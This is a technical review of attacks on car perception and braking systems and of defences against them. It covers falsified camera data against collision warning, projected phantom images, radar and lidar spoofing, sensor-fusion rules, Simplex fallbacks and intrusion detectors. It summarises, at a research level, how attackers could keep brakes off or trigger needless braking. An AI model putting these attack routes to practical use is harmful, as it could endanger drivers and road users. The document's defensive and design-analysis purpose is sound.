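With *E* at 49%, AEB prevents 49% of these crashes if its sensors are unaffected, 25% if the attack deceives it half the time, and 5% if the attack deceives it nine times in ten. The crash data can be used to estimate *E* but not *d*, which depends on the attack route and the car. *d* could be close to zero if someone alters image data inside an OpenPilot device while AEB uses a separate factory camera, and anywhere between zero and one for a pattern on the back of a truck.

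*E* may also be lower in an attack, because PARTS averaged over all the rear-end crashes that drivers caused, while an attacker can aim for the kinds that AEB handles worst. But a slow drift usually ends in a collision at low relative speed, where even late braking can prevent serious injury.

The 49% does not apply to attacks on steering, where AEB helps only if it happens to brake for something ahead, so preventing a crash depends mostly on the driver. In the Mountain View crash, an attentive driver would have had several seconds to correct the steering, whereas the road-pattern attack on OpenPilot moved the car to the lane line in 0.89 seconds. Evidence from ordinary steering failures may therefore overstate how well attentive drivers would handle a fast attack.

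## Attacks on the warning and braking systems themselves

An attack on a car's warning or braking system can prevent it from responding before a collision or trigger it when the road is clear. Needless braking can cause a crash if another vehicle is following closely.

### How false camera data delay a warning

In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) produced both failures in a simulated collision warning system that combines a camera with radar. They falsified only the camera's measurements.

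The system tracks the vehicle ahead with a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate of the distance and speed 20 times a second. It predicts the new values from the last estimate and then corrects the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction).

The weight *K* determines how far each sensor's measurement moves the estimate. Because each prediction starts from the last estimate, a persistent error builds up. For example, a simplified filter might move its estimate a tenth of the way towards the average of the camera and radar distances at each update. If the camera overstates the distance by 10 m and the radar is correct, the average is 5 m too long. The first update adds 0.5 m of error, but after one second (20 updates) the error is 4.4 m.

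The filter calculates *K* from each sensor's expected error alone, so the camera keeps its full weight even when it contradicts the radar.

The warning turns red when the distance to the vehicle ahead falls below

1.2 × *c* + *c*² / (2 × 3.9) metres,

where *c* is the closing speed in metres per second. This leaves room for a driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds and brakes at 3.9 m/s². In the first scenario, the car travels at 60 mph and closes on the lead vehicle at 10 m/s. Without the attack, the driver starts to brake at a gap of 14.6 m and needs 12.8 m, which is just enough. The attack delays the red warning by half a second, so the driver starts to brake at 9.6 m and the car hits the lead vehicle.

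The published distances imply that, at the same braking rate, a driver must react within 1.4 seconds to avoid the crash without the attack, and within 0.9 seconds with it. The delay therefore matters only to drivers whose reaction times fall between those limits, as the mean of 1.1 seconds from the road experiments does. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds crashes either way. The collision is also fairly mild, at a relative speed of about 5 m/s (11 mph), and a driver who reacted in 1.2 seconds and braked hard, at 8 m/s², would avoid it.

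In the second scenario, the lead vehicle is pulling away and another vehicle follows 7 m behind the car. A false red warning makes the driver brake for about two seconds, which shortens the gap behind by 7.8 m and causes a rear-end collision. Ma and colleagues assume that the driver behind is distracted. The crash also depends on extreme tailgating, because at 60 mph a car covers 7 m in a quarter of a second.

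To suppress the red warning for the full half second, Ma and colleagues had to allow large camera errors, up to 18 m in distance and 18 m/s in speed. With both limits at 16, the attack worked in only four of the ten updates, and with both at 14 it worked in none. Most of the error was in speed. At the 18 m/s limit, the camera would measure a vehicle approaching at 10 m/s as pulling away at 8 m/s, while the radar still measured the true speed.

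Comparing the two sensors directly would probably have exposed the attack, but the simulated system did not compare them. The researchers wrote the false values straight into the data, without creating an image that would produce them, and assumed that the attacker knew the filter's settings.

### What to do when two sensors disagree

Comparing sensors shows when they disagree but not which one is wrong. The braking system needs a rule for handling disagreements, and that rule determines what an attacker has to do.

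| Rule for braking | To keep the brakes off | To cause needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect an obstacle | Deceive either sensor | Deceive both sensors |
| One sensor is enough | Deceive both sensors | Deceive either sensor |
| Weighted average of both | Deceive one sensor strongly enough | Deceive one sensor strongly enough |

The same choice affects ordinary errors. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of clear situations, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, the system misses 19% of obstacles but brakes falsely in only 0.01% of clear situations. If one is enough, it misses 1% of obstacles and brakes falsely in about 2% of clear situations.

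Emergencies are rare, so designers have good reason to prevent false alarms by requiring sensors to agree before the system warns or brakes. An attacker can then keep the system from responding by deceiving one sensor. OpenPilot's cruise control had this weakness in the truck simulation by Guo and colleagues, because it ignored an object on the radar when the camera network did not recognise a vehicle.

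A system can also look for disagreement that persists. Berdich and Groza, in *Secure by Design Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Accordance with ISO 21434*, examine a check that compares a reported value with the value that other signals predict. It adds up the differences over time, as the learned controller tested by Chen and colleagues does. Suppose the check ignores differences of up to 1 m and raises an alarm when the excess adds up to more than 20 m. At 20 updates a second, it responds as follows:

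| Constant error in the distance | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 18 m | 0.1 s |
| 2 m | About 1 s |
| 1.2 m | About 5 s |
| 1 m | No alarm |

Such a check would catch errors as large as those used by Ma and colleagues, as long as the attacker cannot also falsify the signals behind the prediction. A remaining error of 1 m hardly matters in a fast approach, but it could matter in a very slow one, where AEB may not start to brake until the gap is about a metre. A lower tolerance would limit the attacker to smaller errors, but ordinary measurement noise would cause more false alarms.

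Using both a camera and a radar gives no protection if an attacker alters the data after the system has combined the two sources. Berdich and Groza, in *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, model a car in which one unit processes the camera and radar data and sends the result over an internal network to the unit that controls braking. Someone with access to that network could change the reported distance without deceiving either sensor. Intrusion detection can block many false messages, but the studies they review report miss rates from zero to almost 50%, depending on the method and the attack.

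### Images that make a car brake

Researchers have made production cars brake for objects that did not exist. In experiments first published in 2020, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph. The car treated the image as an obstacle and slowed to 14 mph. In a second test, a Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road after a screen on the road played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second.

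The Model X in the first test also had forward-facing radar, but radar can't detect a flat projection as an obstacle, so the car seems to have acted on the camera alone. Designers may accept camera-only detection for pedestrians because they reflect radar more weakly than cars do. The car slowed by 4 mph, which is a small drop for emergency braking, so the cruise control may have slowed it without AEB.

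Later work used other kinds of images. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding road signs in printed advertisements, so the attacker would not need to operate a projector at the scene. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes projecting false lane lines in front of research vehicles, an attack on steering that AEB is not designed to catch.

*PHANTOM* (2025) reports an attack using images that exploit perspective, tested in the CARLA simulator at 20 to 50 mph. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the attack succeeded in every run at a distance of 7 to 8 m. If such an image made a car brake for a false obstacle, the short range would limit the effect. At 50 mph, a car covers 8 m in 0.36 seconds, and full braking over that time reduces its speed by only about 6 mph. The danger would be greater if the brakes stayed on after the car passed the image.

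The paper on the Tesla tests also proposed a defence in which four small networks check the lighting, surface, surroundings and depth of a detected road sign. Together they identified 99.4% of the projected signs in the test images without rejecting a real one. The test set contained 5,108 images of real and projected signs combined, so the true false rejection rate could be one in 1,700 or higher. A similar filter for pedestrians would need an extremely low rate, because each false rejection could stop the car from braking for a real person.

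### Deceiving radar

Radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own signal, which takes 0.2 microseconds to return from an object 30 m away. A transmitter that imitates the echo with a different delay can make an object appear at the wrong distance.

In *Who is in Control?*, Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) attacked a radar on a Lincoln MKZ, creating false obstacles and making a real one appear about 4 m to the side of its true position. They fed the radar's detections into Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. In response to false obstacles, the software kept the car waiting at a green light and commanded hard braking at 50 km/h. In another scenario, it would have driven the car into a stationary obstacle that appeared to be out of the car's path.

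The attackers targeted a 60 GHz test radar on the Lincoln's roof while the car drove at about 10 mph in a parking lot. The experiment did not involve the car's factory AEB. The attackers had to know the type of radar and track the car continuously.

Other teams have removed some of these obstacles. Hunt, Angell and colleagues' attack in *MadRadar* (2023) works without prior knowledge of the radar's settings and can add, hide or move objects. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars that created false objects and hid real ones. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov (2021) made a radar falsely show a vehicle braking sharply or accelerating away. The false distance and speed were consistent with each other, so a check for physically impossible motion would not have caught them. False acceleration matters especially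 for AEB because it can make a vehicle ahead seem less dangerous than it is.

The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that mmSpoof, a device developed at the University of California San Diego, has a range of more than 100 m against commercial car radars. The device's developers suggest that a driver could also use it for protection, by mounting it on the back of a car to make a tailgating car brake, according to UC San Diego's *team develops new attacker device to improve autonomous car safety*.

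Distance still limits these attacks. *SoK* (2025) notes that the false signal weakens on its way to the car, and that jamming must overwhelm the radar to hide an object. Sun and colleagues propose two defences. The radar can vary its signal unpredictably, so that a prepared echo no longer matches, or it can check for small peculiarities of the attacker's transmitter. Unpredictable signals may help less against mmSpoof, which alters and reflects the radar's own signal.

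Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has similar weaknesses. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a vehicle running Autoware, another open-source self-driving system, stop abruptly for a nonexistent object. Apart from the Tesla tests, these demonstrations used research vehicles, separate sensors or simulations. None of them shows that a radar attack can prevent a production car's AEB from activating before a collision.

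### The cost of a more sensitive system

AEB could catch more attacks if it braked on weaker evidence, but it would also brake more often without cause. If *p* is the probability of a collision, braking reduces the expected harm when

*p* × harm of a collision > (1 − *p*) × harm of needless braking.

If a collision is 50 times as harmful as needless braking, AEB should brake whenever the probability of a collision, *p*, exceeds about 2%. But 49 of 50 activations at that threshold would be needless. Few drivers would tolerate this, so manufacturers have reason to wait for much stronger evidence, as Toyota apparently did with the Camry.

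Because emergencies are rare, even a system with a tiny error rate can brake needlessly more often than it brakes for a real emergency. Suppose a driver meets one real emergency in ten years and a million harmless situations that briefly resemble one. A system that brakes in one of every 100,000 of those harmless situations would brake needlessly ten times for each emergency.

The danger of needless braking depends on the vehicle behind. At 65 mph, a driver following one second behind is 29 m back. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the following driver does nothing, they collide after 2.7 seconds. A short activation therefore usually leaves enough room, but a long one can cause a crash if the following driver is distracted or too close. The driver of the braking car may also fail to cancel the braking, as most drivers did in the simulator test by Paula and colleagues.

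NHTSA opened two inquiries into unexpected braking in February 2022. One covered about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars and followed 354 complaints of sudden braking while driver assistance was in use. The other covered about 1.7 million Honda Accord and CR-V cars and followed 278 complaints about AEB that braked with nothing in the way. Six of the Honda complaints reported a collision with minor injuries.

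That is one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. These figures do not measure how often the cars braked falsely, because most drivers never file a complaint and some who do may have overlooked a real hazard. But the complaints show that false braking happens without an attacker, so a driver or investigator could easily mistake an attack for an ordinary fault.

Drivers who lose patience with AEB may switch it off, so making the system more sensitive can reduce overall protection. For example, if a more sensitive system prevented 55% of the rear-end crashes that drivers miss, up from 49%, but 15% of drivers switched it off, the overall share prevented would fall to 47%.

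### How independent the second sensor is

The prevention rates that Zhou et al. and Chen et al. measured with independent-sensor AEB would probably be lower against an attacker who can deceive both sensors.

Someone who alters image data inside an OpenPilot device would also need a transmitter near the moving car to deceive the factory radar. An attacker in the truck ahead has an easier task, since the truck could carry both a pattern for the camera and a transmitter for the radar, well within the reported range of mmSpoof. The main additional requirements would be the equipment and the skill to keep the two false readings consistent. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) already describes a coordinated attack on a camera and lidar.

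The benefit of the second sensor also depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose an attack deceives the AEB camera in 50% of cases and the radar in 20%, independently. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the attack keeps AEB from braking in 10% of cases. If both must agree, that rises to 60%. If AEB is 49% effective without an attack under both rules, it would prevent 44% of the crashes that the driver fails to prevent under the first rule and 20% under the second.

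Radar helps little against attacks on steering, even if nobody interferes with it. It does not detect painted lane lines, so it cannot reveal that the camera network has put them in the wrong place.

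## Designing safety layers around learned perception

A second sensor or an extra warning adds cost to every car but helps only in cases the other safeguards miss. The number of such cases depends mostly on what the safeguards have in common.

### Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure is a single event that makes two or more components fail. Low sun can blind two cameras at once, and a pattern on a truck can deceive both the cruise control and an AEB that uses the same network. The probability that two layers, A and B, both fail is

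P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose two safety layers, A and B, each fail in 10% of dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1% of those situations. If B fails in 60% of the situations where A fails, both fail in 6%. An attack that reliably deceives A makes A's failure nearly certain, so the chance that both layers fail is then roughly the chance that B fails under the same attack.

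Testing a safety layer alone does not measure how much protection it adds to the other layers. In the curvature attack simulated by Chen and colleagues, automatic emergency braking with an independent sensor added much less to the driver and command limits than its results when tested alone would suggest.

Running the same program on several computers protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore favours functional redundancy, in which the layers use different algorithms or sensors. The table compares four ways of adding a second source of information to a camera.

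| Second source | What can still mislead both | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another camera with the same network | A pattern that both cameras see, glare, darkness | Protects mainly against altered data from one camera |
| A different network on the same camera | Altered images that deceive both networks, dirt, glare | Networks with similar training data may make similar errors |
| Radar | A pattern combined with a radar transmitter | Often ignores stationary objects, cannot detect painted lines |
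| Lidar | A pattern combined with an object or mirror that misleads lidar | Higher cost, poorer range in fog and heavy rain |

Giving AEB a different neural network from the driver assistance system is the cheapest way to resist printed patterns. Tests on traffic signs suggest that this often works, since only two of 30 combinations deceived a production car. But an attacker who can obtain both networks can compute a pattern that deceives both. Radar forces the attacker to bring other equipment, but this benefit disappears if the software averages the radar and camera readings, as in the cruise control study, where adding radar did not prevent the collisions. AEB therefore needs to be able to act on the radar reading alone.

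There are fewer options for steering. Lidar can detect some lane markings by how strongly they reflect, and a stored map gives the curvature of the road. A car could block sharp turns where the map shows a straight road, but it would need another rule for roadworks and outdated maps.

### What the standards cover

Four documents divide the problem between them, and an adversarial pattern does not fit neatly into any one of them.

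| Document | What it covers | How it applies to a deceived camera |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software | Requires evidence that redundant layers are independent |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a system that works as designed but cannot handle the situation | Fits accidental misreadings, excludes deliberate attacks |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Engineering against cyberattacks over the vehicle's life | Fits deliberate attacks, leaves the choice of defence open |
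| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a carmaker's cybersecurity management and of each vehicle type | Makes risk assessment a legal condition of sale where the regulation applies |

ISO 26262 includes dependent-failure analysis, which covers common causes, such as a shared power supply, and cascading failures, where one component's failure makes another fail. A network that misreads a clear image has not malfunctioned in the usual sense, so an analysis limited to broken parts would not cover this error. Engineers can include it by adding a single pattern that deceives two networks to the list of common causes.

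Berdich and Groza apply ISO/SAE 21434 to AEB. Engineers first define the system and analyze threats and risks, then set security goals and requirements, and they verify each step. In Berdich and Groza's model, an attacker can alter any of six signals: the car's speed, the distance and relative speed of the obstacle, the road's curvature, and the throttle and brake commands.

All six travel over the car's internal networks, whereas a printed pattern enters through the camera lens. The pattern also produces a false distance, but the car's own camera unit sends it, so encrypting or signing the message would not reveal the error. A threat analysis therefore has to treat the scene in front of the car as a point of entry, even though the attacker never touches the car.

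### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can check a short braking rule, but not every image that a network might receive. The Simplex architecture, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), uses this difference by combining a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on dangerous equipment, but they have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

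For cruise control, the safe controller could simply brake, and the monitor would hand over to it while braking can still prevent a collision. Suppose both vehicles travel at 25 m/s (56 mph) and the lead vehicle might brake at 8 m/s². If the following car brakes just as hard, starting 0.2 seconds later, it needs a gap of at least 5 m. If its engineers can guarantee only 6 m/s², because the road may be wet, it needs 18 m. A monitor designed for a wet road would therefore interrupt cruise control at gaps that are safe on a dry road.

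Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this drawback for path-following mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. Their high-performance controller may act freely only in states from which the safe controller is certain to recover. The system enlarges that set of states by choosing among several safe controllers according to the conditions. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults. They also warn that a different method, which continually filters out unsafe commands by correcting them, can make the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

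Simplex was designed for bad controllers, though, and a deceived camera is a different problem. If the monitor receives a gap of 35 m when the true gap is 20 m, it has no reason to intervene. *Perception Simplex* (2022) therefore gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. The detector processes lidar data with a geometric algorithm instead of a neural network. As Bansal and colleagues explain, it is guaranteed to detect an obstacle if

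height of obstacle ≥ *k* × distance + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.2 m, the detector would be certain to find an obstacle 0.5 m high from 30 m away. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops within 30 m from 49 mph, so that would be the highest speed with a guarantee for such obstacles, ignoring any delay before braking.

When this layer finds an obstacle that the network has missed and there is a risk of collision, it ends the trip and stops the car. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, so it does not help a car that is leaving its lane on an empty road.

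Full stops are disruptive, so in Bansal and colleagues' design the safety layer first sends the violated limits back to the driving software and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and brakes if it doesn't. Their proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe plan, that a safe action always exists, and that the safety layer operates only in conditions for which engineers verified it. A road pattern that makes the car swerve in under a second may leave no safe action by the time the check detects the danger.

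They also let the safety layer use the network's lane lines to decide which obstacles are in the way. They classify lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, although both may process the same sensor data. Under attack, that shared input could become a common cause of failure. A pattern that moves the estimated lane might steer the car towards an obstacle and also make the safety layer ignore it.

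### A detector that triggers braking

A monitor can also look for signs of an attack instead of signs of danger. Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, add such a detector to cruise control. In their attack, someone falsifies the car's reading of its own speed on the internal network. The design works as follows:

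1. The cruise control calculates a safe gap of *h* × *v* + *v*² / (2*a*), where *v* is the car's speed, *h* is 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and *a* is a braking rate of about 3.4 m/s².
2. The detector checks the reported speeds and sets a flag *S* to 0 (normal) or 1 (attack).
3. The flag selects the command: acceleration = *S* × (−*a*) + (1 − *S*) × normal command.
4. Once the flag is 1, it stays at 1, and the car keeps braking.

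A gap of *h* × *v* + *v*² / (2*a*) metres prevents a collision if detection takes less than *h* seconds. The car uses up at most *h* × *v* metres before it brakes, and the remaining *v*² / (2*a*) metres are enough for a complete stop.

The proof requires a very large initial gap. At 25 m/s and with a detection delay *h* of 2 seconds, the formula gives 142 m, whereas the version of OpenPilot in the truck simulation would follow at 49 m. The proof also assumes that the car does not exceed its speed at the start of the attack during the delay, but attacks on cruise control usually make the car accelerate. If it accelerated at 2 m/s² for those 2 seconds, it would be about 36 m short of the distance it needs in the worst case, when the lead vehicle has almost stopped. If the lead vehicle were still moving at a normal speed, there would be plenty of room.

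The third assumption is that the detector is perfect. Ben Othmane and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and cite accuracies of 0.97 to 0.99 from other work. When they varied the accuracy in simulation, the time before a crash rose sharply once accuracy exceeded about 0.95. Each result comes from a single run, although they report little variation between repeats.

They give no false-alarm rate, and this rate is critical because the detector's flag never resets. Suppose the detector checks one reading a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal readings. The chance of driving for ten minutes without a needless stop is then 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Limiting needless stops to one per 1,000 hours would allow only one false alarm in 3.6 million readings.

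The simulated attack is also hard to reconcile with the paper's equations. It overstates the car's speed, which should make the car slow down under the printed control law, yet the simulated car collides. The paper is therefore better evidence for the logic of the fallback than for its effect in traffic. The detector ignores the gap to the lead vehicle, so it would not detect an attack that fools the camera either.

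### Recovery without an emergency stop

In *TRACER*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to restore normal driving instead of stopping the car. The trigger for this recovery uses a standard model of how cars follow each other. From the gap, the speed and the relative speed, it calculates how strongly the car's acceleration should respond to a change in each of the three. The researchers recorded the smallest and largest values of each of these responses in attack-free driving. If any value leaves its range, one neural network estimates the true state from the last eight readings and a second chooses the speed.

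This check reacts to false distances. With the paper's settings, a car at 24.5 m/s follows about 33.5 m behind the car ahead. Overstating that gap by 10 m reduces the expected response to a change in the gap by 54%, but overstating it by 1 m reduces the response by only 8%. Whether an 8% change triggers recovery depends on how much the value varied in normal driving.

The researchers simulated six kinds of attack, ten times each, and the trigger worked in all 60 runs. It took less than 0.1 seconds for five of the six kinds. The sixth, which froze the speed reading, took an average of 8.7 seconds to detect (standard deviation 4.0 seconds). Its effect on the traffic was small at first, so the late response may have mattered less. But in the earlier example, a gentle acceleration of 0.5 m/s² closed a 20 m gap in about 9 seconds, and a detector this slow would leave almost no time to respond.

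All the cars drove on a 300 m single-lane ring, and most of the attacks targeted communication. Steady traffic gives narrow ranges, which might cause frequent false alarms in a traffic jam, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. Their recovery method also calculates the new gap from the lead vehicle's true speed, which a car with a deceived camera would have to get from another sensor.

A milder response needs less certainty that an attack is under way. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated lidar-based AEB and cruise control. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3% of highway runs. Slowing down whenever detection became unstable cut this to 9.4% but increased travel time by 6.8%.

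Making AEB wait until an obstacle had appeared in three consecutive frames reduced needless emergency braking by 63.7%. At 20 frames a second, this rule delays braking by a tenth of a second, in which a car at 60 mph travels 2.7 m. The rule worked because most of the false obstacles lasted less than 0.3 seconds. An attacker who can keep a false obstacle in view for longer would defeat it.

One inconsistency weakens these results. AEB was set to brake when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. The lowest time to collision in the attack-free runs was 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of those runs. Ganiuly and colleagues may have measured the threshold and the reported minimum differently, but they do not explain the discrepancy.

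Designing a safety layer for random perception errors does not solve the problem of attacks. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) presents a cruise control that tolerates missed detections, assuming they come and go at random with known rates. If a network misses a vehicle in 10% of frames, with each miss independent, the chance of missing it throughout a given run of eight frames (0.4 seconds) is one in 100 million. An attack can cause such a run when the misses would do the most harm.

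### Which command the car should follow

When the driver, AEB and the driving software disagree, any fixed order of priority creates its own kind of failure.

| Rule | Where it helps | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| AEB first | An inattentive driver approaches a real obstacle | A false obstacle stops the car, or braking blocks a steering correction |
| Driver first | An alert driver recognises a false alarm | A startled driver cancels braking that was necessary |
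| AEB brakes, driver steers | An obstacle ahead and a drift out of the lane occur together | Braking uses up the grip that steering needs |
| Lowest requested speed wins | One source has missed a hazard | Any false request to slow down succeeds |

The mixed attack is weak evidence against putting AEB first, because prevention dropped as soon as the driver had command limits, even without AEB. The simulation could not test a rule that separates braking from steering, because Chen and colleagues programmed their driver to hold the steering wheel still during emergency braking. A driver who reacted to the vehicle ahead therefore stopped correcting the drift.

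Giving the driver priority also has a limit, because it helps only drivers who realise in time that they need to override the system. In the simulator test with a truck behind, most drivers failed to cancel needless braking even though they could have.

Dividing the task by direction fits these attacks best, but the tyres have to do both jobs. Their grip limits the combined force:

√(braking² + sideways acceleration²) ≤ grip limit.

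On a dry road where tire grip limits combined braking and steering to 8 m/s², braking at 90% of that limit leaves 3.5 m/s² for steering, braking at 95% leaves 2.5 m/s², and braking at 100% leaves none. With 3.5 m/s², a driver can stop a sideways drift of 1.7 m/s in half a second, so giving up a tenth of the braking force leaves a useful amount of steering. A car could reduce braking to 90% of the limit whenever the driver turns the wheel firmly during emergency braking, without determining which hazard is real.

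Braking at 90% instead of full force makes the stopping distance about 11% longer. A driver might also steer away from the obstacle into an oncoming car. Lane centering should not be allowed to steer as freely as the driver during emergency braking, because its lane estimate may be wrong.

*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulates false messages between vehicles. The simulated vehicles give priority to emergency-braking messages, then intersection warnings, then ordinary following, and choose the lower speed when requests have equal priority. Each request expires after a limited time. An expiry time would also suit AEB, since a false obstacle could then keep the brakes on only while the sensors kept detecting it.

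### What the car can ask of the driver

An earlier warning gives the driver more time, but when the car is closing slowly, the warning has to be based on something other than time to collision. At 35 mph and a closing speed of 1 m/s, the warning formula in the OpenPilot studies gives an alert at a gap of 6 m. An alert triggered when the gap falls to the distance the car travels in one second would come at about 16 m, almost 10 seconds sooner. Many people follow that closely in dense traffic, so they would hear it often. It also works only if the measured distance is correct, so a network that reports 38 m would suppress this alert too.

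A car can warn the driver that two sensors disagree without determining which is right. If the camera measures a gap of 35 m and the radar measures 20 m, the car can stop accelerating and tell the driver to check the gap. This does little harm when it is unnecessary, but if harmless disagreements lasted long enough to trigger a warning once an hour, someone who used the system for an hour a day would get 365 false warnings a year and perhaps never a real one. The car could just ease off the accelerator in most of these cases and warn the driver only if the disagreement persists.

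Attention monitoring has to work before the attack starts, because reminders take longer than a fast attack. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, including where the driver is looking, and to give increasingly urgent warnings if the driver disengages. If the driver still does not respond, the system must bring the car to a controlled stop. The driver must be able to override the assistance at any time, and manufacturers must monitor their systems in use and report safety-critical events.

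These rules address drivers who stop watching. They help much less when a driver is watching but trusts the car to handle the situation, as in several of the simulator experiments. The controlled stop, which is the fallback for an unresponsive driver, also depends on perception. From 65 mph at a gentle 3 m/s², it takes about 10 seconds and 140 m, and the car has to stay in its lane throughout. If the lane estimate is wrong, the car steers by the same wrong estimate during the stop. A separate source of lane data is therefore more useful in the fallback than in ordinary driving, when the driver may still be able to correct the error.

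### Whether to harden perception first

There is a good case for making the network itself robust instead of relying on backstops. A network that could not be fooled would need no backstop, cause no emergency stops and not depend on a tired driver. Backstops act only after the car has started to move incorrectly, and the road-pattern attack took the car to the lane line in 0.89 seconds. Knowing there is a backstop may also make designers less careful about the network and drivers less attentive.

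Nobody can yet show that a learned perception network cannot be deceived. According to Bansal and colleagues, methods that prove properties of neural networks do not scale to the large networks in modern driving systems. Estimates of a network's uncertainty can flag doubtful outputs but provide no guarantees. In the cruise control study, the image filters that stopped the attack also made the car crash even when there was no attack. Hardening a network against known attack patterns does not address unknown patterns, or the problems posed by glare, fog and parked fire engines.

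Backstops also have limits. Ganiuly and colleagues found that their safeguards reduced collisions by 68.9% overall but could not compensate when an obstacle stayed hidden for long. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that architecture, testing and verification before release complement one another, but that none alone can guarantee that a system will meet only the behaviour its designers expected. It recommends adding a monitor with a safe fallback.

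The benefits of hardening the perception network and improving the safeguards multiply. If an attack endangers the car in 40% of attempts and the safeguards fail in half of those cases, 20% of attempts end in a crash. Halving either rate lowers that to 10%, and halving both lowers it to 5%. This holds only if the attacks that get past a hardened network are no harder for the safeguards to stop than the attacks it blocks, and slow, subtle attacks may well be harder.

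The better first investment therefore depends on the function. For steering, hardening the network or checking its lane lines against another source should come first, because drivers and AEB have so little time to react. For cruise control, a slow attack leaves them seconds to act, so a separate sensor for AEB probably prevents more crashes for the money, if AEB also works at very low closing speeds.

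### What an attack study should report

Designers can compare these options only if studies report more than a single success rate. Five additions would make the results much more useful.

A test can include or omit the driver and the command limits, and AEB can be off, shared or independent, which makes 12 combinations. Chen and colleagues tested seven. The five they left out include the driver with AEB but without command limits. Results for each scenario would show whether the safeguards fail in the same scenarios.

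A study of automatic emergency braking (AEB) should report which sensor supplies the AEB's data, whether the attack reaches that sensor, and what errors the sensor makes. An independent sensor that gets exact data from the simulator is a different safeguard from a real radar. The study should also report any safety checks that the researchers switched off. Gaber and colleagues, for example, state that they disabled the simulator's own safe-distance check while a safety application controlled a vehicle's speed.

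**A distribution of reaction times.** Researchers can run several reaction times and weight the results by how common each one is:

overall prevention rate = sum of (share of drivers × prevention rate at their reaction time).

Suppose 40% of drivers react in 1.0 second, 30% in 1.5, 20% in 2.0 and 10% in 3.5. With the rates that Chen and colleagues measured for the curvature attack, these drivers would prevent 63% of accidents, compared with 48% if every driver took 2.5 seconds. If 15% of all drivers never responded and the rest reacted as above, the figure would fall to 54%. These shares are invented, but simulator experiments could measure the real ones.

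**Crashes and interventions without an attack.** OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 attack-free runs, and in one ordinary approach the car slowed from 21.7 to 9.6 m/s within 4.7 seconds. Without such a baseline, researchers attribute the software's normal faults to the attack. They should also use these runs to count false alarms and needless braking for every safeguard. Neither Ben Othmane and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report these counts. Gaber and colleagues repeat the same routes and random seeds with and without attacks and record each request and the command selected, which makes it possible to trace a crash to its cause.

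A safeguard that stops an attack designed without it in mind may fail against an attacker who knows about it. Researchers should therefore also test an attack designed to get past the warning thresholds, the second sensor and any detector, and state the limits they assume on what the attacker can access. They can publish those limits and the success rate without publishing the attack pattern. They should also report the collision speed, because a safeguard that reduces a 40 mph impact to 5 mph prevents most of the harm even if the attack still counts as a success.
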